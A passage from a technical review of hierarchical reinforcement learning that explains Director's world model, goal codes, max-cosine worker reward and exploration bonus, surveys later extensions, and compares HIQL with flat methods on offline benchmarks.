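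Srivastava and Jerath use potential-based shaping so that the extra reward won't change which policy is best. But Ng and colleagues' guarantee of this relies on a starting potential that the agent can't affect. In Srivastava and Jerath's method, the starting potential also depends on the manager's first subgoal, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply.

They compared the method with HIRO and with HRAC, which limits the manager to subgoals that the worker can reach within a set number of steps. These are the average success rates over five runs of 5 million steps, with standard errors:

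| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4 ± 5.4% | 5.9 ± 5.9% | 0% |
| Ant Push | 18.6 ± 10.7% | 13.4 ± 10.1% | 18.0 ± 18.0% |
| Ant Maze | 82.7 ± 2.4% | 79.0 ± 6.7% | 83.2 ± 3.9% |

The improvement on Ant Fall is large and makes sense, because a small error in placing or crossing the block can ruin the attempt. The other two tasks show no clear difference. HRAC's standard error on Ant Push equals its average score, which happens only when a single run has any success, so one run must have reached about 90% while the other four scored zero. HIRO's scores on Ant Push and Ant Fall are far below the 92% and 66% in its original paper, which trained for twice as long and counted the best policy from each run.

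A manager trained only for predictability could learn to set subgoals that keep the worker still. Srivastava and Jerath keep β, the weight on predictability, small enough for the task reward to dominate, and in Ant Push the worker kept moving towards its subgoals as training continued. They still define subgoals as changes in state variables, as HIRO does. Their agent receives the joint positions and velocities, the body's pose and speed, its x and y coordinates, and the positions of the target and any movable block.

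## Director: how it learns its own subgoals from pixels

HIRO and its successors mostly relied on map coordinates or learned something close to them from a small labelled map. Director, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses neither coordinates nor a labelled map. In its version of Ant Maze, the agent receives a 64 by 64 colour image from a camera on the robot and readings from the robot's own body. It gets a reward only while touching the target.

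Like FeUdal Networks, Director learns its own goal space. It does so largely by learning to reconstruct and predict its camera images, which it can start doing before it has found any reward. A manager then picks subgoals in this space, and a worker tries to reach them.

### One pass of training

Director alternates between acting and learning. One round goes as follows:

1. The agent acts. The manager picks a new subgoal every eight steps, and the worker picks an action at every step. The agent stores the images, actions and task rewards.
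2. After every 16 steps, the agent draws a batch of stored sequences and updates its world model, the network that compresses images and predicts what will happen next.
3. It updates the goal autoencoder, which converts the world model's states into short codes and back.
4. Starting from the states in the batch, it uses the world model to imagine 16 more steps, with the current manager and worker making the choices.
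5. It calculates three rewards along each imagined sequence: the predicted task reward, an exploration bonus and the goal reward.
6. It updates the manager using the first two rewards and the worker using the goal reward alone.

All of Director's parts learn together from the beginning, without the separate practice stage that h-DQN needed. Hafner and colleagues built Director on DreamerV2, a non-hierarchical agent that also learns from imagined experience. Adding the hierarchy took about 250 lines of code and increased computing time by 20%.

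### The world model

Each camera image contains 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. The world model summarizes the image, along with what it has retained from earlier images and actions, as a latent state of 1,024 numbers. It needs this memory because a robot facing a wall can't tell from one image what is behind it.

The world model has four networks:

- The representation network calculates the new latent state from the previous one, the last action and the new image.
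- The dynamics network predicts the new latent state without the image.
- The decoder reconstructs the image from the latent state.
- The reward predictor estimates the task reward from the latent state.

Training minimizes the sum of three errors:

loss = β × KL(state given the image ‖ state predicted without it) + ‖reconstructed image − image‖² + (predicted reward − reward)²

The first two networks output probability distributions because the agent can't be certain what comes next. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. On its own, this term would favour a latent state that never changed, because it would be perfectly predictable, though useless. The reconstruction term prevents this by requiring the state to contain enough information to redraw the image. β sets the balance between the two terms.

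The dynamics network makes imagined practice possible because it can predict many steps ahead without camera images. The decoder plays no part in choosing actions, but it can turn a subgoal into a picture for a person to inspect.

Reconstruction was a risky way to learn a goal space, since it had mostly done badly in Nachum and colleagues' tests. Director also trains its latent states to be predictable from the agent's actions, which may help. Hafner and colleagues tested several parts of the design but left a fuller explanation of why it works to future research.

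### Eight choices among eight classes

The goal autoencoder lets the manager choose a short code, which is easier than setting all 1,024 continuous numbers of a latent state directly. A code such as 3-1-8-2-5-5-7-4 records eight choices, each among eight classes, so there are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible codes. The encoder turns a latent state into a code, and the decoder turns the code back into 1,024 numbers.

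The autoencoder has its own training loss:

loss = ‖decoded state − original state‖² + β × KL(code probabilities ‖ uniform probabilities)

The first term makes the code informative. The second, with β set to 1, encourages the encoder to use all the available classes.

Hafner and colleagues considered using one long list of classes instead, but that would take roughly one class for every distinct state, and the manager couldn't apply what it learned about one class to any other. With eight separate choices, each among eight classes, the manager's network needs only 64 outputs, and nobody decides what any class represents. If the manager learns that class 3 is a good first choice, this affects all 8⁷ = 2,097,152 codes that begin with 3.

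The manager chooses from 16.8 million subgoals, far more than the eight that made its search so easy in the first section. It can still benefit from what the codes represent, although the length of the list would not help a manager that picked codes at random. The autoencoder trains on states the agent has already experienced, so its codes tend to decode into similar states, and the manager can learn which of their features are useful.

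Director does not use the autoencoder's errors to train the world model. Otherwise, the world model might discard useful details that make its states harder to compress.

### Learning from imagined experience

Director stores only images, actions and task rewards, not subgoals, so it doesn't need HIRO's relabelling. A given torque moves the robot's leg the same way however skilled the worker is, so old recordings remain useful for training the world model. The manager and worker learn from new imagined experience, which always reflects their current behaviour. But if the world model predicts badly, both levels learn from inaccurate experience.

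Director's imagined sequences last 16 steps and contain only two manager decisions, while an episode in its Ant Maze lasts 3,000 steps, or 375 decisions. Most imagined sequences therefore end long before any task reward. Director relies on critics, networks that estimate the value of a state, to account for later rewards. The manager has one critic for task reward and another for the exploration bonus, and the worker has one for the goal reward.

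Each critic's estimates enter the return through the following formula:

V_t = r_t + γ × [(1 − λ) × v(s_{t+1}) + λ × V_{t+1}]

Here *v* is the critic's estimate, and the last V is the critic's value for the final state. With λ = 0, the formula uses one imagined reward and the critic's estimate for everything after it. With λ = 1, it adds up all the imagined rewards and uses the critic only for the final state. Values in between mix the two, balancing the critic's errors against the randomness of long sequences.

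For example, suppose the target is 40 steps away, so the manager receives no task reward in its two imagined decisions, and its critic gives the final state a value of 10. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the first decision has a return of 0 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 10 ≈ 9.8. The manager would become more likely to choose that subgoal if the critic had estimated 9 for the starting state, and less likely if it had estimated 11. Both levels also get a small bonus for keeping their choices varied.

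To train the manager, Director keeps every eighth imagined state and adds up the rewards in between. The published formulas then discount once per manager decision, at γ = 0.99. As in the first section's example, this gives distant rewards more weight than discounting by 0.99 at every step, which could explain part of any advantage Director has over an agent that discounts that way.

To train the worker, Director cuts the imagined sequence into two eight-step pieces, each with a single subgoal. At the end of a piece, the worker's critic estimates the goal reward that would follow if the subgoal stayed the same, so the worker can learn to head for places it can't reach in eight steps. This matters in Ant Maze, where the robot takes 50 actions per simulated second, so the manager chooses a subgoal every 0.16 seconds. Hafner and colleagues report that the manager often learns to choose the most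 distant subgoals the worker can reach.

### The manager's two rewards

Besides the task reward, Director's manager receives an exploration bonus, which FeUdal Networks lacked:

exploration bonus = ‖decoded state − original state‖²

The manager's exploration bonus is the goal autoencoder's reconstruction error. The autoencoder learns to reduce this error on the agent's past experience, so it usually reconstructs familiar states well and new ones badly. Until the agent finds the task reward, the reward predictor has only zeros to learn from, and the bonus is the manager's only useful learning signal.

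Without a bonus, the hierarchy could discourage exploration, because the manager might keep sending the worker to places it has often practised reaching and so reaches best. The worker doesn't receive the bonus, so it has no added incentive to try unusual leg movements. It explores by walking to unfamiliar places that the manager has chosen.

Like the bonus from random network distillation, this one can reward the wrong thing. Eight choices among eight classes carry only 24 bits of information, far too little to fully describe 1,024 continuous numbers, so a complicated state could keep earning a bonus long after it has become familiar.

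Before combining the two returns, Director divides each by a running estimate of its standard deviation, so multiplying every game score by ten should make little difference to the balance between them. It then weights the task return by 1.0 and the exploration return by 0.1. Hafner and colleagues used these weights for every task.

### The worker's reward and the shortcut it closes

The worker receives the current latent state and the decoded subgoal, each a list of 1,024 numbers. It doesn't receive the short code because the autoencoder keeps changing during training, so the same code may later represent a different subgoal. Decoding the subgoal keeps most of these changes from affecting the worker.

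Mattes, Schlosser and Herbrich (2023) made the opposite choice in *Hieros*, an agent based partly on Director. In their direct comparison, training on the short codes led to better subgoal completion and higher overall rewards. Their agent has a different kind of world model, so this result may not hold for Director.

The goal reward has to measure how similar the current state is to the subgoal. Hafner and colleagues found that cosine similarity worked better than distance, but it compares only the directions of two vectors, so a state can get the maximum score without matching the subgoal. If the subgoal is (3, 4) and the state is (0.3, 0.4), they point in the same direction and the cosine is 1, even though the state is only a tenth of the way from the origin to the subgoal.

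A worker could exploit this by staying near the origin. Suppose the manager's next subgoal is (−3, 4). The two subgoals are 6 units apart, but a worker at (0.3, 0.4) can move 0.6 units to (−0.3, 0.4) and again receive the maximum reward. This would be reward hacking within the hierarchy, because the worker could earn the maximum reward for any subgoal with a tiny movement and never reach the state the manager chose.

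Hafner and colleagues closed the loophole with a reward they call max-cosine:

goal reward = (g/m) · (s/m), where m is the larger of ‖g‖ and ‖s‖

Here *g* is the subgoal, *s* is the state the worker has just reached, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. In the example, the dot product is 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5. The subgoal has length 5 and the state has length 0.5, so m, the larger of the two, is 5 and the reward is 2.5/25 = 0.1.

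The formula is equivalent to multiplying the ordinary cosine by the shorter length divided by the longer one. The worker therefore has to match both the direction and the length of the subgoal. This is how it compares with three simpler rewards when the subgoal is (3, 4):

| State | Cosine | Dot product | Minus distance | Max-cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4) | 1 | 2.5 | −4.5 | 0.1 |
| (3, 4) | 1 | 25 | 0 | 1 |
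| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 24 | −1.4 | 0.96 |
| (30, 40) | 1 | 250 | −45 | 0.1 |

The plain dot product has the opposite fault to the cosine, since it gives the worker ten times as much reward for overshooting to (30, 40) as for reaching the subgoal. Negative distance gives the highest reward at the subgoal, but its size depends on the scale of the latent space. Multiplying every latent value by ten would make the distances ten times as large but leave max-cosine unchanged.

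FeUdal Networks also used a cosine, but to compare the subgoal with the direction in which the state had moved. Director compares the subgoal with the state itself, so a worker that reaches the subgoal can keep earning reward by staying there.

Choosing the worker's reward formula was reward engineering, though Hafner and colleagues had to do it only once for all their tasks. In a 2022 blog post, they explained that the worker can devote all its capacity to reaching subgoals because it learns from this reward alone.

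Max-cosine still doesn't show the worker how to reach the subgoal. The world model's training doesn't require similar latent states to be only a few steps apart, so the reward can mislead the worker when a wall is in the way, much as straight-line distance can. *DHP* (2025) instead proposes a discrete reward based on whether one state is reachable from another, and argues that hierarchical agents learn better with it.

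### The limits its designers listed

Hafner and colleagues kept Director simple and listed several design choices that might restrict its performance. One is that the manager picks a new subgoal only every eight steps. If the worker reaches its subgoal after three steps, it has to wait five more for a new one, and the manager can't replace the subgoal early if something unexpected happens. The researchers suggest switching as soon as the worker reaches its subgoal, or training a separate network to decide when to switch.

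Another limitation is that a subgoal specifies the whole latent state, including details that don't matter for the task. Bagaria and colleagues later raised this objection. Hafner and colleagues suggest masks that would let the manager specify only the relevant parts.

Director also has only two levels, because its world model predicts one step at a time. Two manager decisions take 16 imagined steps. If a third level chose once for every eight manager decisions, two of its choices would take 128 steps, and two choices at a fourth level would take 1,024. Hafner and colleagues suggest learning a model that predicts further ahead in a single jump. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same criticism of Director's one-step model.

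Mattes and colleagues addressed this by giving each level its own world model, so the design can extend beyond two levels. They kept Director's max-cosine reward and its codes, which consist of eight variables with eight classes each. They dropped reward hiding, and each level learns from a weighted sum of task reward, goal reward and a novelty bonus. They left the random part of the latent state out of the subgoals because the lower level has less control over it.

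*Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (Xiang and Liu, 2026) starts from a pretrained system that has a separate high-level predictor and normally finds subgoals by searching through many possibilities. Xiang and Liu replaced the search with a small network trained on recorded experience, leaving the predictor unchanged. The mean success rate rose by 19 to 36 percentage points on three simulated control tasks and stayed the same on a fourth. Unlike Director, their network needs someone to supply the final goal.

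The last limit is that Director's manager has no built-in knowledge that its codes stand for states. It learns by trial and error which codes to choose. Yet the manager's critic can estimate the value of any state, including a decoded subgoal, and Hafner and colleagues suggest encouraging the manager to choose subgoals with high estimated value. This could speed up learning, but the manager might then set valuable subgoals that the worker can't reach.

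Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2025) point out in *Multi-Resolution Skills for HRL Agents* that the autoencoder does not prevent the manager from choosing unreachable subgoals. It learns to reconstruct states without regard to the agent's current position, so the manager can choose a state at the far end of the maze as easily as one nearby. An unreachable subgoal isn't always a mistake, because the manager's reward depends on where the worker ends up, and a distant subgoal may send the worker in a useful direction. Such subgoals are less useful when the worker needs precise guidance.

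Sharma and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with one that learns from pairs of recorded states a fixed number of steps apart. Its decoder receives the current state as well as the code, so each code represents a change from that state. They trained four versions, for changes over one, two, four and eight manager intervals, and the manager learns which to use.

The best distance varies because the decoder's predictions are never exact. If a subgoal is 0.1 units too far to one side, the worker heads about 6 degrees off course when the subgoal is 1 unit away, but only about 0.6 degrees when it is 10 units away. Distant subgoals therefore produce smoother movement, but nearby ones keep the agent from cutting corners.

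A fifth version ignores the current state, much like Director's original autoencoder. The agent relies on it early in training, then gradually shifts to the others as they learn enough varied changes to be useful. Sharma and colleagues report that the new system considerably narrows the gap between hierarchical and flat agents on tasks that require agility. The recorded pairs show that the agent once covered the distance in the time allowed, though the current worker may not be able to do it again.

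## Director: what the experiments showed

Hafner and colleagues tested Director on two sets of tasks that give no reward until the agent has completed a long sequence of actions. They compared it with two flat agents, which have no manager. DreamerV2 has no exploration bonus, while Plan2Explore trains several networks to predict what will happen next and rewards the agent for reaching states where their predictions differ, which are usually unfamiliar.

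### Mazes seen through a camera

In the first set of experiments, a simulated four-legged robot has to find a fixed target in one of four mazes of increasing size. An episode lasts 3,000 steps, or one minute of simulated time, and the robot's score is the number of steps it spends touching the target. Unlike HIRO's ant, the robot gets no coordinates, no distance-based reward and no nearby practice targets, but Hafner and colleagues gave the walls different colours so that it could use them as landmarks.

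Each agent ran with five random seeds. DreamerV2 solved only the smallest maze. Plan2Explore made some early progress there but never learned to reach the target reliably, because its leg movements were so chaotic that the robot often flipped over. Neither flat agent succeeded in the larger mazes. Director learned to reach the target reliably in all four mazes, though the larger ones took longer.

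Plan2Explore's failure shows a problem with giving a walking robot a novelty bonus at every time step. An unusual leg position is as unfamiliar to the robot as a new corridor, and much easier to reach.

Sharma and colleagues later ran Director again on a medium and a large maze and compared it with DreamerV3, a newer flat agent. Over four seeds, Director averaged 2,035 and 1,982 out of a possible 3,000, so it spent about two thirds of each episode at the target. DreamerV3 scored zero in both mazes, even though it trained about four times as often. This is good evidence that the original result wasn't a fluke or the product of an outdated baseline.

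### Stepping on pads in order

In a maze, the robot has to learn both how to walk and where to go. The second set of tasks, called Pin Pad, doesn't involve learning to walk. The agent moves a black square in four directions and activates coloured pads by stepping on them. It gets 10 points for activating all the pads in the right order, then restarts from a random position. Each episode lasts 2,000 steps. The bottom of the screen shows which pads the agent has activated, so it doesn't need to remember them.

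With three pads, the agent only has to choose between going round clockwise and anticlockwise. If the order around the loop is still all that matters, there are 6 possible loops with four pads, 24 with five and 120 with six.

DreamerV2 sometimes found the right order with three pads but never with more. Plan2Explore did much better with three, earned some reward with four, struggled with five and failed completely with six. Director found the right order in every version. The gap between Director and Plan2Explore grew with the length of the sequence, as we would expect if a manager helps with long tasks. Plan2Explore's trouble with walking can't explain this gap, because this task only involves moving a square around.

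### Tasks that need little planning

Hafner and colleagues also tested Director on 55 Atari games, 20 control tasks such as walking and balancing, the survival game Crafter, and levels from DeepMind Lab. Most of these need little long-term planning, so the main question was whether the hierarchy would hurt performance. They tried the standard version, in which the worker learns only from the goal reward, and another in which it also learns from the task reward, weighted half as much.

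The standard version learned a wide range of tasks but fell short of DreamerV2 overall. Adding the task reward closed the gap, and the median Atari score relative to human players was then higher than DreamerV2's. To save time, both agents trained less often than DreamerV2 had in earlier work, so this was not a comparison with DreamerV2 at its best.

The goal-driven worker was weakest at control tasks. *On the benefits of pixel-based hierarchical policies for task generalization* (Cristea-Platon, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) reports that Director did worse than flat DreamerV2 on most of them. They suggest that a hierarchy helps when a task combines several skills, such as walking and navigating in a maze, and that running requires only one.

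Sharma and colleagues' experiments show the same division. These are average scores with standard deviations, and the last column is their extension of Director, which offers the manager subgoals at several distances:

| Task | Director | DreamerV3 | Multi-Resolution Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze, medium | 2,035 ± 470 | 0 | 2,299 ± 296 |
| Ant Maze, large | 1,982 ± 280 | 0 | 2,224 ± 395 |
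| Robot arm, push | −52 ± 9 | −87 ± 7 | −36 ± 8 |
| Robot arm, pick and place | −41 ± 8 | −94 ± 3 | −29 ± 5 |
| Cheetah, run | 435 ± 129 | 922 ± 6 | 866 ± 29 |
| Quadruped, run | 719 ± 20 | 937 ± 15 | 925 ± 19 |
| Walker, run | 701 ± 19 | 856 ± 12 | 745 ± 21 |
| Hopper, hop | 380 ± 55 | 487 ± 85 | 511 ± 56 |

Director beat DreamerV3 on the first four tasks, which have sparse rewards. The arm gets −1 at every step until it succeeds, so scores closer to zero are better. Director lost on the last four tasks, which have dense rewards, and on two tasks that involve swinging up a pole. DreamerV3 trained more often, which may explain some of these losses. It probably doesn't explain most of the gap on the cheetah task, because the extended version of Director doubled the original's score there while training no more often.

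Sharma and colleagues attribute Director's poor control scores to its manager, which can choose subgoals the worker can't reach. Their tests only partly support this. They trained three agents, each with subgoals at a single fixed distance of 16, 32 or 64 steps. On the cheetah task, these agents scored 484, 329 and 511, not clearly better than Director's 435. They also restricted their fully trained agent to the kind of subgoal Director uses, which ignores the robot's current state. It still scored 846, compared with 861 for the full system. An agent can therefore perform well with Director's kind of subgoal, at least on this task. Much of the benefit may come from training with a mixture of distances, which could give the worker more varied practice.

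The DeepMind Lab results are also weaker evidence for hierarchy than they appear. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments*, Avila Pires, Behbahani and colleagues (2023) trained a different flat agent, Muesli, on the same two levels as Hafner and colleagues. When trained mostly on stored experience, Muesli matched the published results of both Director and DreamerV2 after the same amount of play. The researchers also point out that the version of Director that kept up with DreamerV2 on these levels was the one whose worker received the task reward.

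### Taking Director apart

To find out which parts of Director mattered, Hafner and colleagues replaced or removed them one at a time.

One experiment removed Director's goal autoencoder, so the manager had to set all 1,024 numbers of a subgoal directly. This worked surprisingly well in some environments but failed where rewards were sparser. The manager learns by trial and error, so it probably can't search such a large space when it gets few rewards.

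They then changed the worker's reward. Max-cosine and two simpler rewards based on the dot product all worked well, even though the simpler ones encourage the worker to overshoot its subgoal. Negative distance did much worse. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the dot product lets the manager mark parts of a subgoal as unimportant by setting them to zero. For example, if the subgoal is (5, 0), the states (4, 0) and (4, 3) both earn a max-cosine reward of 0.8, so the second number makes no difference. With max-cosine, this holds only if the state vector is no longer than the subgoal. The two states' distances from the subgoal are 1 and about 3.2, so a worker rewarded for reducing distance would have to correct the second number too. If this explanation is right, Director can already ignore some irrelevant details, which partly answers Bagaria and colleagues' objection to recreating whole scenes.

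Max-cosine was less reliable in a different hierarchical agent. In *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, it produced higher peak scores than a distance-based reward on a task with a running robot, but performance varied widely and sometimes collapsed. The agent learned more slowly but more steadily with the distance-based reward. With only three runs of each, the comparison is suggestive at best.

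Finally, Hafner and colleagues gave the exploration bonus to the manager, the worker, both or neither. In Ant Maze, the agent succeeded only if the manager received it. Giving it to the worker as well made the leg movements too chaotic and hurt performance. On the standard benchmarks, the agent didn't need the bonus.

### Hierarchy or exploration bonus?

Director has both a hierarchy and an exploration bonus, while DreamerV2 has neither, so comparing them can't show which one matters. Hafner and colleagues included Plan2Explore to separate the two. Its failures show that adding a bonus to a flat agent is not always enough. But Plan2Explore measures unfamiliarity by disagreement between predictions, whereas Director uses the goal autoencoder's error, so Director might simply have the better bonus.

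The last ablation makes this less likely. Director's own bonus didn't work in Ant Maze when only the worker received it, and the hierarchy didn't work without a bonus for the manager. The best explanation is that the hierarchy and the bonus work together, as intended.

However, the experiments did not include two flat agents whose results could weaken this reading. The first would receive Director's bonus directly. The worker-only version of Director is a poor substitute for this agent, because its worker must also pursue subgoals from a manager that has learned nothing useful. The second would explore by keeping to one kind of behaviour for many steps. Nachum and colleagues matched most of HIRO's results with such agents, but nobody has reported the same test against Director.

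The agents also seem to value distant rewards very differently. Because Director's manager discounts only once per decision, a reward 500 steps away keeps about 53% of its value for the manager but only 0.7% for a flat agent that discounts at every step. The same applies to the bonus. A flat agent that discounted as slowly as the manager would have made a fairer comparison in the large mazes. Hafner and colleagues leave separating the reasons for Director's performance to future work.

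*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tests the value of subgoals. A flat planner using a learned world model never succeeded in making a robot arm pick up a cup or a box and place it somewhere else. When the researchers gave the planner a picture of the arm at the point of grasping as an intermediate target, it succeeded in 80% of trials with each object, the same as a hierarchical planner given the same pictures. So the world model was good enough, and the flat planner lacked only a suitable subgoal. Because people chose that subgoal, the test shows that good subgoals can help a great deal, but it doesn't show that an agent can find them.

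When *DHP* tried giving the bonus for reaching states that the agent's model represented badly, the agent went to an unfamiliar state and stayed nearby, which produced poor data for learning to plan routes. *DHP* instead rewarded unfamiliar movements from one state to another and unfamiliar stretches of path, so the agent had to keep moving to earn the bonus.

### Pictures of subgoals

Hafner and colleagues used the world model's decoder to look at the subgoals Director chose. In the medium maze, the manager first sent the robot towards a purple wall in the middle, then to the target, and then towards a brown wall behind it, which made the robot step onto the target. The manager used more intermediate subgoals early in training and fewer once the worker could travel further on its own.

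In Crafter, the manager set wood, a pickaxe and a sword as goals by choosing images that showed them in the inventory at the bottom of the screen. At nightfall, it chose images of a small cave or an island, where the player could hide from monsters. For a walking robot, the images showed a body leaning forward with both feet off the ground and a shifting pattern on the floor, and the worker had to find the leg movements.

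In Pong, the manager set subgoals that showed a higher score on the scoreboard, and the worker had to learn how to beat its opponent. This is reasonable for an easy game, but it weakens the claim that the worker does without the task reward, because a subgoal that shows the score can give the worker much the same information. In the six-pad task, the manager also directed the worker mostly through the display of activated pads. Director may therefore be harder to train without giving the worker the task reward when progress isn't visible on the screen. The mazes are a cleaner test because they have no such display.

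The images also leave out part of each subgoal, because a latent state can include speeds, which a still picture can't show. Hafner and colleagues think the manager's subgoals for the walking robot probably include a high forward speed as well as a pose. The images don't show which details the worker will act on either. In a DeepMind Lab level where the agent collects balloons, the worker reached the right balloons even when the wall textures in the subgoal didn't match those around the agent.

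### Reusing the worker on new tasks

A worker that has learned to reach many subgoals should be useful for more than one task. Cristea-Platon and colleagues tested this by training Director and DreamerV3 on groups of related tasks. Both took about the same time to learn to make a two-legged robot walk at various speeds, but Director learned twice as fast with a four-legged one. Director also did better at speeds outside the training range.

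They then trained the four-legged robot to find a green ball in a small square room, with a reward based on distance, and tested it in new places without further training:

| Test | Director | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same room, balls reached per episode | 29.5 | 12 |
| Larger room, balls reached per episode | 14 | 3 |
| Maze with one corner, success rate | 100% | 90% |
| Maze with two corners, success rate | 60% | 0% |

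The table doesn't measure only how well each agent reuses its skills. The two agents had performed about equally in the first row's room during training, and the difference in the tests came from a change to the reward. Both agents receive the reward as an input, and during training it indicated how far away the ball was. For the tests, the researchers fixed it at −8 until the robot touched the ball. DreamerV3 had apparently come to rely on the distance information, while Director relied more on the camera, which is a real advantage.

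Further training in the two-corner maze gives clearer evidence. The agents needed the following numbers of steps to solve it:

| Training | Director | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 1,920,000 | 1,560,000 |
| Continue training the whole agent | 960,000 | 660,000 |
| Continue training only the manager and world model | 220,000 | not applicable |

Director learned more slowly than DreamerV3 when the whole agent had to learn, whether or not it started from scratch. When the researchers kept the worker fixed, because the robot could already walk, Director learned three times as fast as DreamerV3. The hierarchy helped because it let them reuse the worker and retrain the rest of the agent.

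### Longer strides and higher levels

Even if a manager helps by making fewer decisions, longer intervals between decisions don't always help more. In Cristea-Platon and colleagues' walking tests, Director's default interval of eight steps worked better than shorter or longer ones. Avila Pires and colleagues found a similar pattern with H2O2, their hierarchical agent, which can choose between subgoals and primitive actions. It performed best with a limit of 7 steps per subgoal, worse with 16 and worst with 32. With the longest limit, it spent about half of its first 2 billion frames requesting subgoals that it estimated were unattainable.

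They also found that a wider choice of subgoals could hurt performance. H2O2 did best when they compressed its goal space heavily, and making the subgoal vectors longer than 32 numbers lowered its score. They conclude that subgoals help only if they make the manager's problem easier than the original task.

A fixed interval of any length works badly for some problems. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) uses Director as a baseline on planning problems where an agent must divide a limited budget between stages. To fit Director's fixed interval, the researchers made it spend the same amount at every stage, which rules out saving for later. They did this to expose the limitation, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Director would perform on problems that suit it.

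*Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* tested an agent with a world model for its upper level. On four simple navigation and control tasks, the agent at best matched a flat one. It did worst with the running robot, whose legs each learned a reasonable movement but often failed to work together.

The researchers traced part of the problem to the upper level exploiting errors in its model. In one test, entering a circle earned the agent a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The model was slightly wrong at the circle's edge, so the upper level found imagined routes that collected the reward several times without ending the episode. In the actual environment, the agent went straight to the circle and then jittered around the edge. The upper level could exploit the model because it chose from a continuous range of high-level actions, including some that weren't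 in the model's training data. Director's world model receives only primitive actions, so its manager can't feed it unfamiliar high-level actions, though the worker's actions can still lead to states the model predicts badly.

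## Hierarchies learned from recorded data: HIQL and its successors

The agents described so far had to find sparse rewards by exploring. An agent that learns from recorded data can skip this exploration if the data already covers the states it needs to pass through, but it still has to work out which recorded actions lead towards a distant goal. Learning from recorded data therefore tests whether a hierarchy has benefits beyond better exploration, which accounted for most of HIRO's advantage.

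### Learning without a task reward

In offline goal-conditioned learning, the agent trains on a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions of its own during training. Each recording is a sequence of states and actions, with no rewards. After training, the agent is given a target state and has to reach it in as few steps as possible.

Nobody has to design a reward for each task, because the agent gets −1 at every step until it reaches the target and 0 when it arrives. Without discounting, the value of a state is therefore minus the number of steps left. The training targets come from the recordings. A recording of 1,000 states contains 499,500 pairs of an earlier and a later state, and each pair is an example of reaching a target. Levy and colleagues' agent learned from its own failed attempts in much the same way.

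### HIQL: one value function, two policies

Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, trained a manager and a worker in this setting. Their method, hierarchical implicit Q-learning, has three parts:

- The value function V(s, g) estimates the value of state *s* when the target is *g*.
- The manager receives *s* and *g* and proposes a subgoal for the agent to reach *k* steps later.
- The worker receives *s* and the subgoal and chooses an action.

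Ordinary Q-learning is risky here because it assumes the agent will take the action with the highest estimated value, even if no recording contains that action. If the estimate is too high, an agent limited to recordings can't discover the error by trying the action. HIQL therefore trains its value function only on recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out well. It multiplies the squared error by τ when the recorded outcome is better than the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is worse. Suppose two outcomes follow a state equally often in the recordings, one worth −10 and the other −20. With τ = 0.5, the estimate settles at the average, −15. With τ = 0.9, it settles at −11, close to the better outcome.

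Both policies then learn by imitating the recordings, with more weight on the parts that made progress:

manager's weight = exp(β × [V(s_{t+k}, g) − V(s_t, g)])

worker's weight = exp(β × [V(s_{t+1}, s_{t+k}) − V(s_t, s_{t+k})])

The manager learns to propose states that the recordings reached *k* steps later, and the worker learns the actions that led there. With β = 1, a stretch of recording that brings the agent 3 steps closer to its goal gets e³ (about 20) times the weight of one that brings it no closer.

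When the states are images, the manager predicts a short code instead of a whole image. HIQL takes this code from a middle layer of the value network, so the code is learned along with the values and needs no separate training. Director instead learned its codes by reconstructing states.

Only the worker is trained on the recorded actions, so the value function and manager can also learn from recordings without actions, such as videos. Park and colleagues tested this by removing the actions from three quarters of the recordings. The success rate stayed at about 88% in one large ant maze but fell from 53% to 38% in a larger one, though results there varied widely between runs.

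### Why distant targets are hard

Park and colleagues argue that a flat policy does poorly with distant targets because neighbouring states have nearly the same value. Their example is an agent on a line that can step left or right. If the target is 100 steps to the right, the states to the agent's right and left have true values of −99 and −101, a difference of 2. If value estimates are typically off by 10%, each has an error of about 10, and their difference has an error of about 14. By Park and colleagues' formula, the agent then steps the wrong way 44% of the time, compared with 50% if it chose at random.

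A manager that compares states 10 steps away on either side sees values of −90 and −110. The difference is 20, while the error in that difference is still about 14, so the manager chooses wrongly 8% of the time. The worker's subgoal is only 10 steps away. The worker compares values of −9 and −11, which again differ by only 2, but the error in the difference is now about 1.4, so it also chooses wrongly 8% of the time. Together, they step the wrong way at most 16% of the time, even though they use the same inaccurate value function as the flat agent.

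This works only with a suitable interval *k*. With k = 2, the manager's options are too similar, and with k = 50, the worker's subgoal is too far away. In either case, the limit on the error rate rises to 39%.

The calculation assumes that the errors in the estimates are independent. A neural network tends to make similar errors for similar states, and these partly cancel when the agent compares neighbours, so a flat policy should do better in practice than the calculation suggests. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail. They also measured how often agents chose the correct action in image-based mazes the agents hadn't trained on. For targets at least 50 steps away, HIQL was right 60% of the time and its flat counterpart 48%. For all targets, the figures were 68% and 60%. HIQL's advantage grows with distance, as the argument implies, but it is much smaller than in the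 example.

### Results with coordinates and with images

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, built a broader test with 85 datasets of simulated walking, object handling and drawing. They compared HIQL with five flat methods. These are success rates on some of the tasks that come in two versions, one with exact readings of the state and one with only 64 by 64 camera images:

| Task | HIQL, state | Best flat method, state | HIQL, images | Best flat method, images |
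|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, medium | 96% | 95% | 93% | 94% |
| Ant maze, large | 91% | 83% | 53% | 84% |
| Ant maze, giant | 65% | 16% | 6% | 47% |
| Moving one cube | 15% | 68% | 89% | 60% |
| Moving two cubes | 6% | 40% | 39% | 10% |
| Drawer, window and buttons | 38% | 51% | 49% | 25% |

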